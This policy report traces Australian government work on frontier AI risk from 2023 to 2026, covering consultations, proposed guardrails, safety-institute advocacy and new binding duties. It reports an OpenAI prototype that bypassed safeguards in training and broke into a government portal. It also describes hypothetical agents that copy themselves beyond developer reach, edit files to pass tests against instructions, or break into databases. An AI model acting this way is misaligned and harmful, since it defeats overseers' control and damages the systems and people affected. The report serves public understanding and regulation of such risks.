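# Frontier and Catastrophic AI Risk in Australian Policy

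## What frontier AI risk means and who handles it in Australia

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, currently the large models that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build and sell around the world. Since 2023, Australian governments have been working out what to ask of these companies. For most of that time, the federal government relied on existing law, voluntary guidance and international declarations. On 10 November 2026, less than five months after an OpenAI model broke into an Australian government website, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced binding safety and security duties for frontier AI companies and a regulator to enforce them. Both depend on new legislation, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026).

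### The basic terms

A general-purpose AI model is one that people can use or adapt for many tasks. A large language model, for example, can draft letters, write software and answer questions about chemistry. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, contrasts such models with conventional tools, which do one job. This breadth makes the models hard to regulate by intended use, since a model sold as a programming assistant can also help someone break into a computer. Australian officials also call AI as a whole a "general-purpose technology", comparable to electricity, as in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australian Government response* (2026) to a Senate inquiry. That phrase describes the entire field and its economic reach rather than any particular model.

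"Frontier" is a relative term. A model that led the field in 2024 is unremarkable in 2026, so anyone drafting a law has to choose a threshold (computing power, measured capability, perhaps company size) and keep updating it. The Australian government uses the term "frontier AI companies", meaning the developers. It therefore doesn't have to list models, but it still has to decide which companies count.

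Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale, such as mass casualties or the failure of essential services. Examples include an engineered pathogen that kills many thousands of people and the loss of power and water across a state for weeks. AI could contribute to either through misuse or loss of control.

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. For example, an extortion gang might direct a model to find an unrepaired flaw in a water utility's software and write code to exploit it. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, already treats part of this as a present problem. It warned that frontier AI is cutting exploit timelines "from days to hours", as reported in Digital Watch's *Australia warns of serious frontier AI cyber risks*. Whether the gang's attack would be catastrophic depends on its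 scale. An attack on one small utility with manual backups might disrupt a town for about a week.

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its developers' or users' intentions and people cannot reliably stop or correct it. An example would be an AI agent (a system that takes actions by itself, such as running commands or browsing websites) that copies itself onto servers its developer cannot reach and keeps working after the developer has revoked its access. Governments have begun to plan for milder events. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, the British AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament that the country must prepare for serious incidents in which agents "behave unexpectedly or act beyond their instructions". This description is broader than loss of control because it includes agents that an operator could switch off at once.

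Misaligned behaviour, the weakest of these terms, means any action by an AI system that departs from what its developer or user intended, whether or not it does harm. The best-known Australian example is the Medicare portal incident of 18 June 2026. CNA's *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) reports that a prototype OpenAI model bypassed safeguards during training and hacked into a government website.

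Plenty of misaligned behaviour is trivial. For example, a programming agent might edit a settings file to make a test pass, even though its user told it to leave the file alone. The behaviour is misaligned because the agent broke a rule, but it does no harm if the user notices and reverses the change in a minute. Such episodes can still be worth recording, since the same tendency could do damage in an agent with access to a hospital network. One practical objection to reporting every episode to a government is that it would soon have more reports than it could read. In November 2026, the Australian government accepted recommendations that included considering mandatory company reporting of misaligned behaviour or cyber incidents, Xinhua reported.

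The Medicare portal incident is harder to classify. The model entered a real system without permission, though a health statistics site is far less critical than a power grid. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model uses the internet improperly, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). This suggests that the check was missing or weaker in June. The behaviour was plainly misaligned, but people can reasonably disagree about whether it was a brief loss of control, which depends on whether OpenAI's staff could have stopped the model had they been watching.

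### The harms that most Australian AI policy addresses

Most of what Australian governments have written about AI concerns harms other than catastrophic ones, such as a lender's model marking down applicants from certain suburbs, a retailer collecting too much personal data, or an agency letting software decide a benefit claim without human review. In March 2024, the Senate set up its first inquiry into the uptake of AI. The risks named in the Parliament of Australia's *Terms of reference* were "bias, discrimination and error". In another inquiry, the Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit (2024) asked whether public servants had enough visibility of the output of AI systems and the decisions made with them.

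The emphasis had changed little by mid-2026. On 20 July, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026), the government released five AI consumer safety priorities. The Attorney-General's Department says these include a digital duty of care under the communications minister, privacy reform under the Attorney-General, workplace safety under the employment minister, and changes to consumer law to deal with practices such as surveillance pricing in shops.

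These harms usually have an identifiable victim and involve an organisation in Australia that chose to use the system, so privacy, consumer and discrimination law can apply. Frontier risks can arise before a product exists. OpenAI's prototype was still in training when it entered the Medicare portal, so it had no customers and no Australian business had deployed it.

The two groups of harms overlap. A break-in at a health data portal is both a privacy and a security problem, and the digital duty of care, which would make AI companies responsible for building in safety by design, might apply to some of the same developers. But a model can pass every test for bias and still be very good at writing malicious code. Official summaries tend to list both groups together. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), a page introducing a review by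 independent experts, groups the harms as malicious use, malfunction and systemic risk. Its examples are cyber attacks, misleading information and effects on the labour market. Misuse belongs under malicious use. Loss of control is an extreme kind of malfunction, but a reader would be unlikely to infer it from the example "misleading information".

### What a country that imports its models can do

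Australia mainly uses frontier models that foreign companies have developed. The Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit noted in 2024 that most AI tools in use in the country came from overseas, and Albanese warned in July 2026 against "subcontracting our national sovereignty and security to the control of foreign monopolies", in a speech covered by Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. An Australian government cannot walk into a laboratory in San Francisco and inspect it. It does have some levers:

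- Market access: Parliament can set conditions for companies that operate in Australia, an approach that Clayton Utz's *From Principles to Power Points* found signalled in the July speech and that the six duties announced in November would put into practice.
- Government purchasing: agencies can refuse to buy a model or can write safety terms into the contract, although the technology firms that gave evidence to senators in October, as Hendry (2026), in *'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra*, reported, wanted purchasing power used to favour local suppliers.
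- Local training: the government can attach terms to the training of new models in Australian data centres, such as the early access for security agencies that a parliamentary committee proposed in October 2026.
- Shared testing: Australian specialists can examine models jointly with other governments, and with developers that agree to cooperate.
- Security advice: ASD can tell Australian organisations how to protect themselves, as it does in an alert titled ASD's ACSC's *Risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations*.

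Of these, only conditions on market access can bind a developer that neither trains models in Australia nor sells to its government. Their force is probably limited, since Australia is a small market and a company could respond to heavy demands by withholding its newest product, which would disadvantage Australian users. Their reach also depends on how legislators write them. A rule about products on sale would not have applied to the prototype that entered the Medicare portal, but a rule about the company's conduct could have. Xinhua reported that the standards Albanese described in November do extend to security controls at all stages of development and deployment. Security advice can make an Australian target harder to break into, but it does not change the model.

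### Who does what in Canberra

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources has done most of the policy work. It ran the consultations of 2023 and 2024, including one on its *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings*. The government later dropped the paper's ten binding requirements. The department is also responsible for the National AI Plan, which the government released on 2 December 2025 (*Australian govt releases national AI plan*).

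The Australian AI Safety Institute sits inside the same department. Ministers announced it on 25 November 2025 and said it would be operating by early 2026, according to MLex's *New AI safety institute to respond to risks, harms, Australian government says* (2025). It tests models, studies emerging risks and advises. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, part of the National AI Plan, gives it the job of supporting existing regulators with independent advice. That is narrower than the enforcement role suggested by some early coverage, such as Information Age's *Bravo Australia to establish AI Safety Institute*, which reported that the institute would ensure AI companies complied with Australian law.

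ASD handles the technical side of cyber security and publishes alerts through its Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC). It is also a technical partner of Australia's AI Safety Institute, according to the Institute's *About us*. The Department of Home Affairs is responsible for national cyber security policy, the protective security rules that federal agencies must follow, and the security regulation of critical infrastructure such as electricity and water.

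The newest body is the Office of AI in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Albanese set it up on 15 July 2026 to speed up Australian Standards for AI, which the government expects to legislate in early 2027. *AI in Australia's interests*, the July release by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, is mostly about data centres: who pays for new power supply, how much water a site may use, and where it should go. Safety is one of several compliance requirements in the release. The department also published the *Terms of Reference* for the rapid review that followed the Medicare portal incident. By September 2026, much of the government's work on frontier AI had therefore moved from the industry portfolio to the Prime Minister's own department, though that work included dangerous models only after the security incident.

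Parliament's committees investigate and make recommendations, which the government is free to ignore. The government took until 1 April 2026 to respond to a Senate committee's November 2024 report. In August 2026 Parliament created a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (Hastie, Duniam and Violi, 2026) described it as an Opposition initiative backed by the government. The joint committee's mandate names national security and the adequacy of existing laws, according to Clayton Utz's *From patchwork to playbook*, so it fits frontier risk better than the Senate committee's 2024 terms of reference. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* noted that the joint committee's final report in November made more than 40 recommendations, including a permanent parliamentary committee on AI,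 and that none of them is law.

### Timeline, June 2023 to November 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2023 | The industry department publishes the discussion paper *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* |
| November 2023 | Australia signs the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI safety summit, in the United Kingdom |
| January 2024 | The government publishes its interim response to the discussion paper |
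| 26 March 2024 | The Senate sets up the Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence |
| May 2024 | Australia signs the Seoul Declaration |
| September 2024 | The industry department proposes ten mandatory guardrails |
| November 2024 | The Senate committee publishes its final report |
| 25 November 2025 | Ministers announce the Australian AI Safety Institute |
| 2 December 2025 | The government releases the National AI Plan |
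| March 2026 | The government releases its expectations for data centres and AI infrastructure |
| 1 April 2026 | The government tables its response to the Senate committee |
| 18 June 2026 | An OpenAI model gains unauthorised access to the Medicare statistics portal |
| 15 July 2026 | Albanese announces the Australian Standards for AI and the Office of AI |
| 20 July 2026 | The government releases five AI consumer safety priorities |
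| August 2026 | Parliament sets up the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence |
| September 2026 | The Medicare portal incident becomes public and the government commissions a rapid review |
| 12 October 2026 | The Joint Select Committee sends its early advice to Albanese |
| 10 November 2026 | The government accepts the review's 18 recommendations and announces the six duties and a regulator |
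| November 2026 | The Joint Select Committee delivers its final report |

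## How the 2023 and 2024 consultations treated general-purpose models

Between June 2023 and September 2024, the Australian government published a discussion paper on AI regulation, an interim response to the submissions, and a proposals paper containing the ten mandatory guardrails. Only one of the discussion paper's twenty questions was about general-purpose models, but the proposals paper treated them as a separate regulatory category. The government later dropped the guardrails, but they show what officials were prepared to ask of frontier developers, and what officials had not yet worked out, almost two years before the Medicare portal incident.

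### The June 2023 discussion paper

The industry department opened its consultation on 1 June 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the consultation paper, *Safe and responsible AI*, then industry minister Ed Husic said the paper surveyed existing regulation in Australia and overseas and looked for gaps.

The Australian Government excluded national security, military uses, intellectual property and labour market effects from the paper's scope, but included "dual-use" AI, meaning AI with both civilian and military uses. This boundary was awkward for general-purpose models. For example, a language model that can help someone attack a power station was in scope as dual-use AI, but also fell under the exclusion for national security.

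Cornwalls' *Mind the Gap* (2023), a law firm's guide to the consultation, reproduces all twenty questions. In question 19, the department asked how a risk-based approach might apply to large language models and to multimodal foundation models, which handle images or sound as well as text. It also asked whether Australia should ban any high-risk AI outright. Its examples, social scoring and some facial recognition, are ways that organisations use AI on people rather than abilities a model might have, such as designing a pathogen.

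Under a risk-based approach, the rules get stricter as the risk rises. According to King & Wood Mallesons' *Have your say on the regulation of artificial intelligence in Australia*, the top tier in the department's draft covered "very high impacts that are systemic, irreversible or perpetual". A pandemic would fit that description, but the department's examples were surgical robots and self-driving cars. The duties suited those examples and included an impact assessment reviewed by outside experts, published explanations of the system, and extra risk management. An assessor can examine what a robot will do in an operating theatre, but a language model has no single use to examine.

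The paper's examples of AI bias also came from particular uses. Parliament of Australia's *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*, a chapter of a Senate report, quotes cases about predicting reoffending, grading students and sorting job applicants. Gradient Institute's *Submission response to AI regulation discussion paper* (2023) objects that the proposed approach neither acknowledged nor addressed the new public safety risks of frontier models.

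### The interim response of January 2024

The consultation drew more than 500 submissions, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australian Government's interim response to safe and responsible AI consultation*. The Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024) went much further on frontier models than the consultation questions had. The government conceded that current regulation did not sufficiently address the risks of these models and recognised a need to consider specific obligations for people who develop, deploy and use them. It also named "substantial risks to humanity from frontier AI" in its guiding principles as one of the problems Australia would help to address.

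In their submissions, many respondents wanted rules that apply before harm occurs, both for frontier models and for high-risk uses. They proposed measures such as testing before release and licences for high-risk development. Respondents also criticised the risk-based approach because they thought it would miss unpredictable risks from frontier models. They most often placed the danger of catastrophic and unforeseen harm at the stage when a model delivers its outputs, rather than during data collection or training. That seemed reasonable in 2023, but in 2026 an OpenAI model entered the Medicare portal while it was still in training.

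The government's commitments were narrower than the problems it had identified. It promised to consult on mandatory guardrails for organisations that develop or deploy AI in high-risk settings, to have the National AI Centre write a voluntary safety standard, and to discuss the labelling of AI-generated material with industry. None of these action points mentions frontier models, which came under international work instead. There, the government said its focus was the risks from frontier AI "not being developed in Australia". Husic's *Action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible* likewise described the response as targeted towards the use of AI in high-risk settings.

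The government also repeatedly used the word "legitimate" to describe the high-risk settings where it wanted safeguards for AI. That description fits a hospital or a recruitment agency but not an extortion gang, and a developer whose model helps the gang may never have offered it for high-risk work. Guardrails that depended on the setting would therefore have missed most misuse unless they also covered the model. The government acknowledged that the 2023 paper had left out security and that many respondents had raised it anyway. It referred them to the national cyber security strategy and to further work with other countries.

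### Which models the 2024 proposals covered

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' September 2024 proposals paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that people can use, or adapt, for "a variety of purposes", either directly or as part of another system. The definition, which the department based on amendments to a Canadian bill, sets no minimum size, ability or level of danger. The paper's examples include OpenAI's GPT language models, the image generator DALL-E and the video generator Sora.

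An AI system could count as high-risk because of its use. To decide, an organisation would weigh the severity of the system's possible effects on human rights, health and safety, legal position, particular groups and society as a whole. A service that scans CVs and judges applicants would be high-risk, but software that fills in payroll forms from attendance records probably would not.

General-purpose models could also qualify regardless of how they are used. The department's first reason was that people can apply these models in contexts the designers never planned for, so nobody can list all the risks in advance. Its second reason was that by the time a harm becomes foreseeable, it may be too late to prevent it.

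The department was less clear about which general-purpose models it meant. At one point it restricted the category to "advanced, highly-capable" models. Eleven pages later, it wrote that the government proposed to apply the guardrails to all general-purpose models. It also asked respondents whether the government should do so, and how the guardrails might be adapted for "low-risk and high-risk" general-purpose models, which implies that some are low-risk. The proposal to cover every model was probably the department's starting position, because it is the most explicit of these passages.

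The department also asked whether it should identify high-risk models by the same principles as high-risk uses, by a technical measure, or on the advice of a scientific panel or the government. For the technical measure, it suggested a threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ "FLOPS". The European Union and the United States had used these figures for the total number of calculations used to train a model, but the department's glossary defines FLOPS as calculations per second, a measure of a computer's speed.

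A computing cluster that performs 10¹⁹ useful calculations per second would reach a total of 10²⁵ in about 12 days and 10²⁶ in about 116 days, running at the same speed throughout. A law based on the glossary would have measured the speed of the hardware, regardless of what anyone trained on it. The glossary's wording was presumably a mistake, and lawyers would probably have caught it before a bill reached Parliament.

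### What the proposals paper contains on weapons, agents and loss of control

The department cited catastrophic risk as one reason to act before harm occurs. It listed "potential for catastrophic harm, such as via weaponisation" among the features that make AI suited to preventive regulation. It also compared AI with food safety, pharmaceuticals and chemicals, where governments take precautions despite scientific uncertainty. The department did not name a weapon or explain how a model might help someone make or use one.

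The department wrote more about cyber attacks, warning that AI lowers the barriers for unsophisticated attackers and increases the threat to critical infrastructure, and that misuse or failure of AI could expose unknown vulnerabilities in common business software. It gave far more space to disinformation, including a list of seven ways AI affects democracy.

The department defined agentic AI as AI that can carry out tasks with many steps in pursuit of a high-level goal, with little or no human oversight. Its examples were sending emails, browsing the web and giving instructions to physical equipment. The department judged current abilities to be limited or at an early stage, and said "a subset of researchers" believed agents could become advanced enough to take on autonomous powers.

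The department said loss of control may arise when automated processes "deviate from the constraints set by humans". Like the British minister's description of AI incidents, this is broad enough to include agents that someone could switch off. The department added that the likelihood and severity of loss of control were unclear because few researchers had assessed them. That was a fair account of the evidence in 2024, but the department drew few conclusions from it. None of the ten guardrails deals specifically with a model that resists correction or escapes its developer's servers.

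It did recognise that new abilities can emerge as developers use larger models, more data and more computing power, and that developers may not anticipate them. This is a good reason to test a model for dangerous abilities even when nobody intends to use them, and the department made such testing one of the guardrails.

### What a frontier developer would have had to do

The guardrails applied to developers, who design, build, train, adapt or combine models, and to deployers, who supply or use an AI system to provide a product or service. One company can be both. OpenAI develops its GPT models and deploys them in ChatGPT. Some of the guardrails, such as those on complaints and on telling people when they are dealing with AI, have little bearing on catastrophic risk. The following would have mattered most to a frontier developer:

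- Risk management (guardrail 2): The developer would have to identify known or foreseeable risks, eliminate or reduce them, and keep watching for new ones. Its measures would have to be proportionate to the severity and likelihood of each risk. For a general-purpose model, it would answer for all the foreseeable ways in which its clients might use the model.
- Testing (guardrail 4): The developer would have to test the model before placing it on the market and monitor it afterwards. General-purpose models would also need adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to draw out dangerous abilities.
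- Human oversight (guardrail 5): The developer would have to build the system so that people can understand it, supervise it and intervene. Where supervision in real time is impractical, a person should be able to review the system's operations afterwards and reverse a decision if necessary.
- Information for others in the supply chain (guardrail 8): The developer would have to tell deployers about the model's abilities, limitations, risks, data sources and main design decisions, subject to protection for trade secrets. Deployers would have to report adverse incidents and significant failures back to the developer.
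- Records (guardrail 9): The developer would have to keep technical documentation, including its test methods and results, and hand it to the relevant authorities on request. Any organisation training a large state-of-the-art model with potentially dangerous emergent abilities would also have to disclose the training run to the Australian government.
- Conformity assessment (guardrail 10): Before releasing the model, someone would have to check compliance with the other guardrails and certify it. That could be the developer, a third party or a government body. The developer would repeat the check periodically and after any change that significantly affected compliance.

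The department put general-purpose models in their own category because their risks are unforeseeable, yet it asked developers to manage only risks that are "known or foreseeable". Adversarial testing narrows this gap by turning some unforeseen risks into known ones. But testers can only find what they look for, and the department did not list the dangers that every developer should test for, such as help with biological weapons.

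Human oversight is also poorly suited to some frontier risks, such as the theft of a hospital's patient records, because the harm can't be reversed. It is better suited to decisions like an AI system's refusal of a loan, which a bank can review and reverse the next day.

Industry mostly worried about duplicate regulation. The AIIA (2024), a technology industry body, asked the government to align conformity assessments with those of the European Union and Canada and with international standards, so that companies would not face a separate Australian process. This would have suited foreign frontier developers, which were already preparing for the European rules.

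The government published a Voluntary AI Safety Standard alongside the proposals. The standard mirrored the guardrails, but it was practical guidance for Australian organisations and did not give any authority power over foreign frontier developers. The National AI Centre's Guidance for AI Adoption, published in October 2025, is also voluntary, so it creates no enforceable duties for those developers.

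### An example: a foreign model that helps with cyber attacks

Suppose the guardrails had become law, and a company in California finishes training a large language model in March. Its staff find that the model can locate unknown flaws in business software and write code to exploit them, well enough that an amateur using it could do a professional's work. In June the company starts selling access in Australia through its own chatbot, and an Australian accounting-software firm builds the model into its product. In August an extortion gang uses the chatbot to break into a hospital network in Melbourne.

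The duty to disclose training runs is the earliest that might apply. It covered "any organisation", but elsewhere the Department of Industry, Science and Resources described the guardrails as rules for those developing and deploying AI in Australia, and this company trained its model in California. The duty also depended on whether the model had potentially dangerous abilities, which staff often discover only once a model exists, so the company could honestly have believed in January that it had nothing to disclose. With a threshold based on computing power, the company would have known before training began whether its model met the condition, but the department had only asked about such a threshold.

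Between March and June, the company would have to carry out adversarial testing, which in this case reveals the problem. It would then have to reduce the risk, perhaps by training the model to refuse certain requests and by checking who its customers are. The department wrote that risk management could mean finding risks so severe that an organisation should reconsider deployment, but that decision would remain with the company. The company might also be allowed to carry out its own conformity assessment. Since the guardrails set no level of cyber ability at which a model becomes too dangerous to sell, a certificate would show that the company had followed the process, but not that the remaining danger was acceptable.

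In June, the accounting-software firm would be entitled to a description of the model's abilities and risks. It could then block requests for code in its own product, but this would not affect the gang, which uses the chatbot.

After the attack in August, the guardrails would place no duties on the gang because they did not apply to end users, though criminal law would still apply. Deployers would have to report adverse incidents to developers, but the Californian company is both the developer and the deployer of the chatbot, so it would be reporting to itself. A regulator that knew about the incident could ask for the company's records. However, the guardrails contained no duty to tell the Australian government about it. In the passage on disclosing training runs, the department noted that the European Union requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents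 to its AI Office, but it did not propose the same for Australia.

Whether anyone could enforce these duties would have depended on the legislation. The department offered three options and did not choose between them:

| Option | How it would work | Effect on the Californian company |
|---|---|---|
| Amend existing laws sector by sector | Each existing regulator adds guardrails to its own rules | Probably little, since checks before release are possible only where a sector's law already allows them, as with medical products |
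| Pass a framework law | Common definitions and guardrails take effect when other laws refer to them | Uncertain, since the department warned that existing regulators might lack the power to reach developers |
| Pass an AI Act | A new law creates stand-alone duties, with an independent AI regulator to cover the gaps | Designed to cover developers, through new powers to impose duties before release |

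The eSafety Commissioner was the closest thing to an existing regulator for such a company. Its industry standard for certain generative AI services was due to take effect in December 2024, but that standard concerns illegal and restricted content, such as child sexual exploitation and pro-terror material, and would not have covered a model's ability to break into networks.

None of the options included an express power to block a release or order a model off the market. Parliament might have made certification a condition of sale under an AI Act, and the regulator could then presumably have acted against a company that released an uncertified model. It is less clear what the regulator could have done about a certified model that later proved dangerous. The department left the details of enforcement and liability until the government had chosen an option. It also did not propose that foreign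 developers appoint a representative in Australia, so a regulator might have had nobody in the country to serve with an order.

The outcome would be worse if the company published the model for anyone to download. The gang could then run it on its own computers and remove the safeguards, and the company could not watch for misuse or cut off access. The department recognised that open-source models raised separate problems and asked what duties their developers should have, but it made no proposal.

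### Every general-purpose model or only the strongest

The case for covering every general-purpose model is that the rule would be simple and would not need constant updating. Developers could not avoid it by staying just below a threshold. This approach also fits the department's reasoning about unforeseeable uses, and Canada had proposed it.

A model can be versatile without being dangerous. A small model that runs on a phone, drafts messages and translates menus would meet the department's definition, and its developer would face the same requirements for adversarial testing, record keeping and conformity assessment as the developer of the world's most capable model. Because a "developer" includes anyone who adapts a model, these requirements might also have applied to a ten-person firm that adjusts a free model for its own staff. The department asked how far a deployer should be able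 to change a model before counting as a developer. It also acknowledged that record keeping could burden small businesses, and suggested that they might file less detailed documents. AIIA warned that complex compliance could hold back smaller companies. Covering every general-purpose model is hard to reconcile with the Australian Government's earlier promise, in its interim response, to let low-risk AI flourish "largely unimpeded".

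Thresholds avoid this problem but create others. A developer can estimate how much computing power it will use before training begins, and the department called computing power a potentially significant predictor of risk. But the relationship between the two changes over time. As chips become cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more models each year, including some far behind the frontier. Better training methods also let developers reach the same abilities with fewer calculations, so a dangerous model can fall below the threshold. The choice between the department's two figures would also have mattered, since one is ten times the other.

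A threshold based on ability is closer to what governments care about. It would cover the Californian model in the example no matter how little the company spent on training it. But test results are available only after training, and they depend on how hard the testers try. Once most new models pass a test, it also no longer distinguishes frontier models. An expert panel could keep adjusting the criteria, but companies would then be less certain which rules would apply to a model they were about to build.

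The European Union combined the approaches. It placed basic duties on all general-purpose models and further duties on those that pose "systemic risk", which it judges by measures such as a model's complexity, test performance and number of users. The department described this system and asked whether a subset of the guardrails, or different ones, might suit general-purpose models. A similar system was probably the most workable option for Australia. It would require documentation for every model, and adversarial testing, disclosure and outside assessment for models above a threshold set by a regulator. The threshold would still go out of date, but a regulator could revise it faster than Parliament could amend an Act.

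The department also wanted its chosen approach to match other countries' rules, since foreign companies develop most of the highly capable models. That became harder in January 2025, when the Canadian bill lapsed because Parliament was prorogued, and President Trump revoked the American order that had required developers to report on powerful models. Of the three foreign schemes the department had described for general-purpose models, only the European Union's remained.

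## What safety researchers and advocacy groups asked for

While the industry department consulted on AI regulation in 2023 and 2024, a few Australian charities, companies and university researchers pressed it to go further on frontier AI. Their two main requests came to be a government institute that could test advanced models and an Act of Parliament to bind the companies that build them.

### The groups and their connections

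Good Ancestors, a charity run by Greg Sadler, coordinates much of this advocacy. Good Ancestors Policy's *Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2023), a submission to the state parliament, describes the organisation as dedicated to "reducing existential risk", meaning the risk of events that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future. Sadler also speaks for Australians for AI Safety, the campaign behind the open letters. The charity and the campaign are closer to one effort than to two independent ones, though many people outside the charity have signed the letters.

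Harmony Intelligence is a start-up that tests frontier models for AI labs and governments, looking for dangers such as cyber attacks, bioterrorism and loss of control. In 2024 its chief executive, Soroush Pour, gave evidence to the Senate committee in the same session as Sadler, and he also signed the 2025 letter. Pour has a commercial interest, since a government that tests models would probably buy services from firms like his. Good Ancestors later named Harmony Intelligence as an example of a company the government should support.

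The Gradient Institute complained in 2023 that the government's approach ignored the public safety risks of frontier models, and it later made its own submission to the Senate. Its chief executive answered the committee's questions for 45 minutes, according to the institute's *Bill Simpson-Young presents to Senate committee* (2024).

Among university researchers, Michael Noetel, Alexander Saeri and Jess Graham of the University of Queensland have been the most closely involved, because they ran the opinion survey that the campaign cites. Saeri was also one of two Good Ancestors contacts for people who wanted to help with the campaign's first letter. The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, which supports projects linked to effective altruism, paid for the 2024 survey. Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and many people in it give high priority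 to AI risk. The campaign's press releases do not name its donors.

### The open letters and the election scorecard

Australians for AI Safety launched in July 2023 with a letter to Ed Husic, then the industry minister. *Australians call for AI safety to be taken seriously* (2023) lists the letter's four requests, which were that Husic recognise catastrophic and existential risks, address them alongside better-known risks despite their uncertainty, work with other countries on international governance, and support research into AI safety.

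In Australians for AI Safety's *Australian AI leaders join global call for safe AI*, Sadler complained that Husic had dismissed such harms as "darkly negative". One signatory, the Deakin University AI professor Richard Dazeley, wanted regulation to require transparency from AI labs. But the letter was mostly a call for attention and contained no detailed proposal for a law. Good Ancestors was more specific in its own submission to Husic's consultation, proposing an Australian laboratory to assess and build safe models, more AI expertise in government, and legal accountability for harm caused by AI. In November 2023, Husic represented Australia at the Bletchley summit, where, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, governments discussed risks "especially at the frontier of development".

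The campaign then narrowed its requests. Its 2024 joint submission to the Senate inquiry, signed by more than 40 Australian AI experts, called for an AI safety institute. On 24 March 2025, it published a second open letter asking the next government for an institute and an Australian AI Act. The supporters named in Australians for AI Safety's *AI Leaders Call for Safety Commitments Ahead of the Federal Election* (2025) include Toby Ord, an Australian philosopher at Oxford who writes about existential risk, and Paul Salmon, a professor who studies human factors in complex systems.

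*Australians for AI Safety launches new election campaign* describes the organisers' requests as "calibrated to what can realistically be achieved". It cites forecasts of about a 40% chance of a hung parliament, which would have given small parties and independents more bargaining power.

On 30 April, three days before the vote, the campaign released a scorecard of party positions on the two requests. The Greens, the Animal Justice Party, the Indigenous-Aboriginal Party of Australia and Trumpet of Patriots backed both, as did Senator David Pocock and some other independents. The Libertarian Party generally opposed them as "government schemes". Neither Labor nor the Coalition, the only two groups likely to form a government, took a clear position. According to Australians for AI Safety's *Study reveals record-low public trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Coalition accused Labor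 of failing to act but did not commit to either policy.

After Labor won, the campaign sent the letter to the new industry minister, Tim Ayres, on his first day, 14 May 2025, and to his assistant minister, Andrew Charlton. By then the letter had hundreds of signatures. Australians for AI Safety's *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts* (2025) counts experts, public figures and concerned citizens together, so it is hard to tell from the total how many Australian AI researchers agreed.

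### The case for a safety institute

Australia already had the National AI Centre, but its job was to help businesses adopt AI. Sadler told the Senate committee that this was a "competing requirement" with safety, and asked for an institute on the British model that would focus on next-generation systems. *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock* quoted this evidence and recommended that the government fund a national AI safety centre in the next budget. Good Ancestors' *Commonwealth Senate Inquiry on Adopting AI* (2024) proposed that the institute evaluate advanced systems, drive research on their safety, and work with similar bodies abroad.

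The campaign also argued that Australia had already committed to a safety institute, because it read the Seoul Declaration of May 2024 as committing each participant to create or expand one. By 2025 it was describing Australia as the only signatory that had not done so. Ord argued that without technical expertise of its own, Australia would have little say over systems that would increasingly affect it. Pour told senators that an institute could help create a new export industry. Australians for AI Safety's *AI Experts Call for National Safety Institute* (2024) cites a forecast that the global market for AI safety checks could be worth US$276 billion by the end of the decade.

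Some support came from industry. Lee Hickin of Microsoft told the same inquiry that there was value in Australia joining the international network of institutes. His support is perhaps unsurprising, as the proposed institute would have had no power over Microsoft. Good Ancestors wanted a technical body separate from any regulator, which made the request inexpensive and fairly uncontroversial. However, such an institute can examine an unreleased model only if the developer agrees.

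A hearing in October 2026 showed how much politicians still relied on outside experts. Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, had written in the *Guardian* that it was "disappointing" the Joint Select Committee had not asked OpenAI's Jason Kwon harder questions. *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* (Brookes, 2026) reports that the committee's deputy chair, Senator Jonathon Duniam, demanded to know why Walsh had not supplied the questions himself.

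### The case for an AI Act

Good Ancestors, a charity, supported the broad direction of the September 2024 guardrails and thought that duties such as risk management could make a real difference at leading AI labs. Its main objection was that the department proposed the same rules for every model, developer and deployer. Its paper *Mandatory Guardrails* predicted "overregulation, underregulation, or both". That criticism seems right, since small firms and frontier developers would have faced the same requirements.

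The charity set out its alternative on 29 August 2025, in a submission to the Department of Home Affairs on the next stage of the national cyber security strategy. Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025) proposes an AI Act with three main parts:

- Transparency: leading developers would have to publish a safety framework, which explains how the company manages dangerous abilities, and a scorecard for each new model that covers abilities such as hacking and deception.
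- Standards: a regulator or minister could require developers and deployers to follow internationally recognised standards, and could adopt new ones without waiting for Parliament to amend the Act.
- Open-weight models: a developer that publishes a model's weights (the numerical parameters that anyone needs in order to run it) would have to meet a higher standard for its safeguards.

The argument for the third part is that nobody can recall or repair a model once people have downloaded it. Good Ancestors cited research in which models complied with less than about 5% of dangerous requests with their safeguards in place, and about 95% after the researchers removed the safeguards. But an Australian Act would have limited force here, because a developer with no business in Australia could publish a model abroad and Australians could still download it.

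Good Ancestors also asked for mandatory safety testing both during a model's development and before its release. Such a rule could have applied to the OpenAI prototype that entered the Medicare portal less than ten months later. The charity had described a similar case, in which a user asks an agent to gather market research and the agent breaks into confidential databases.

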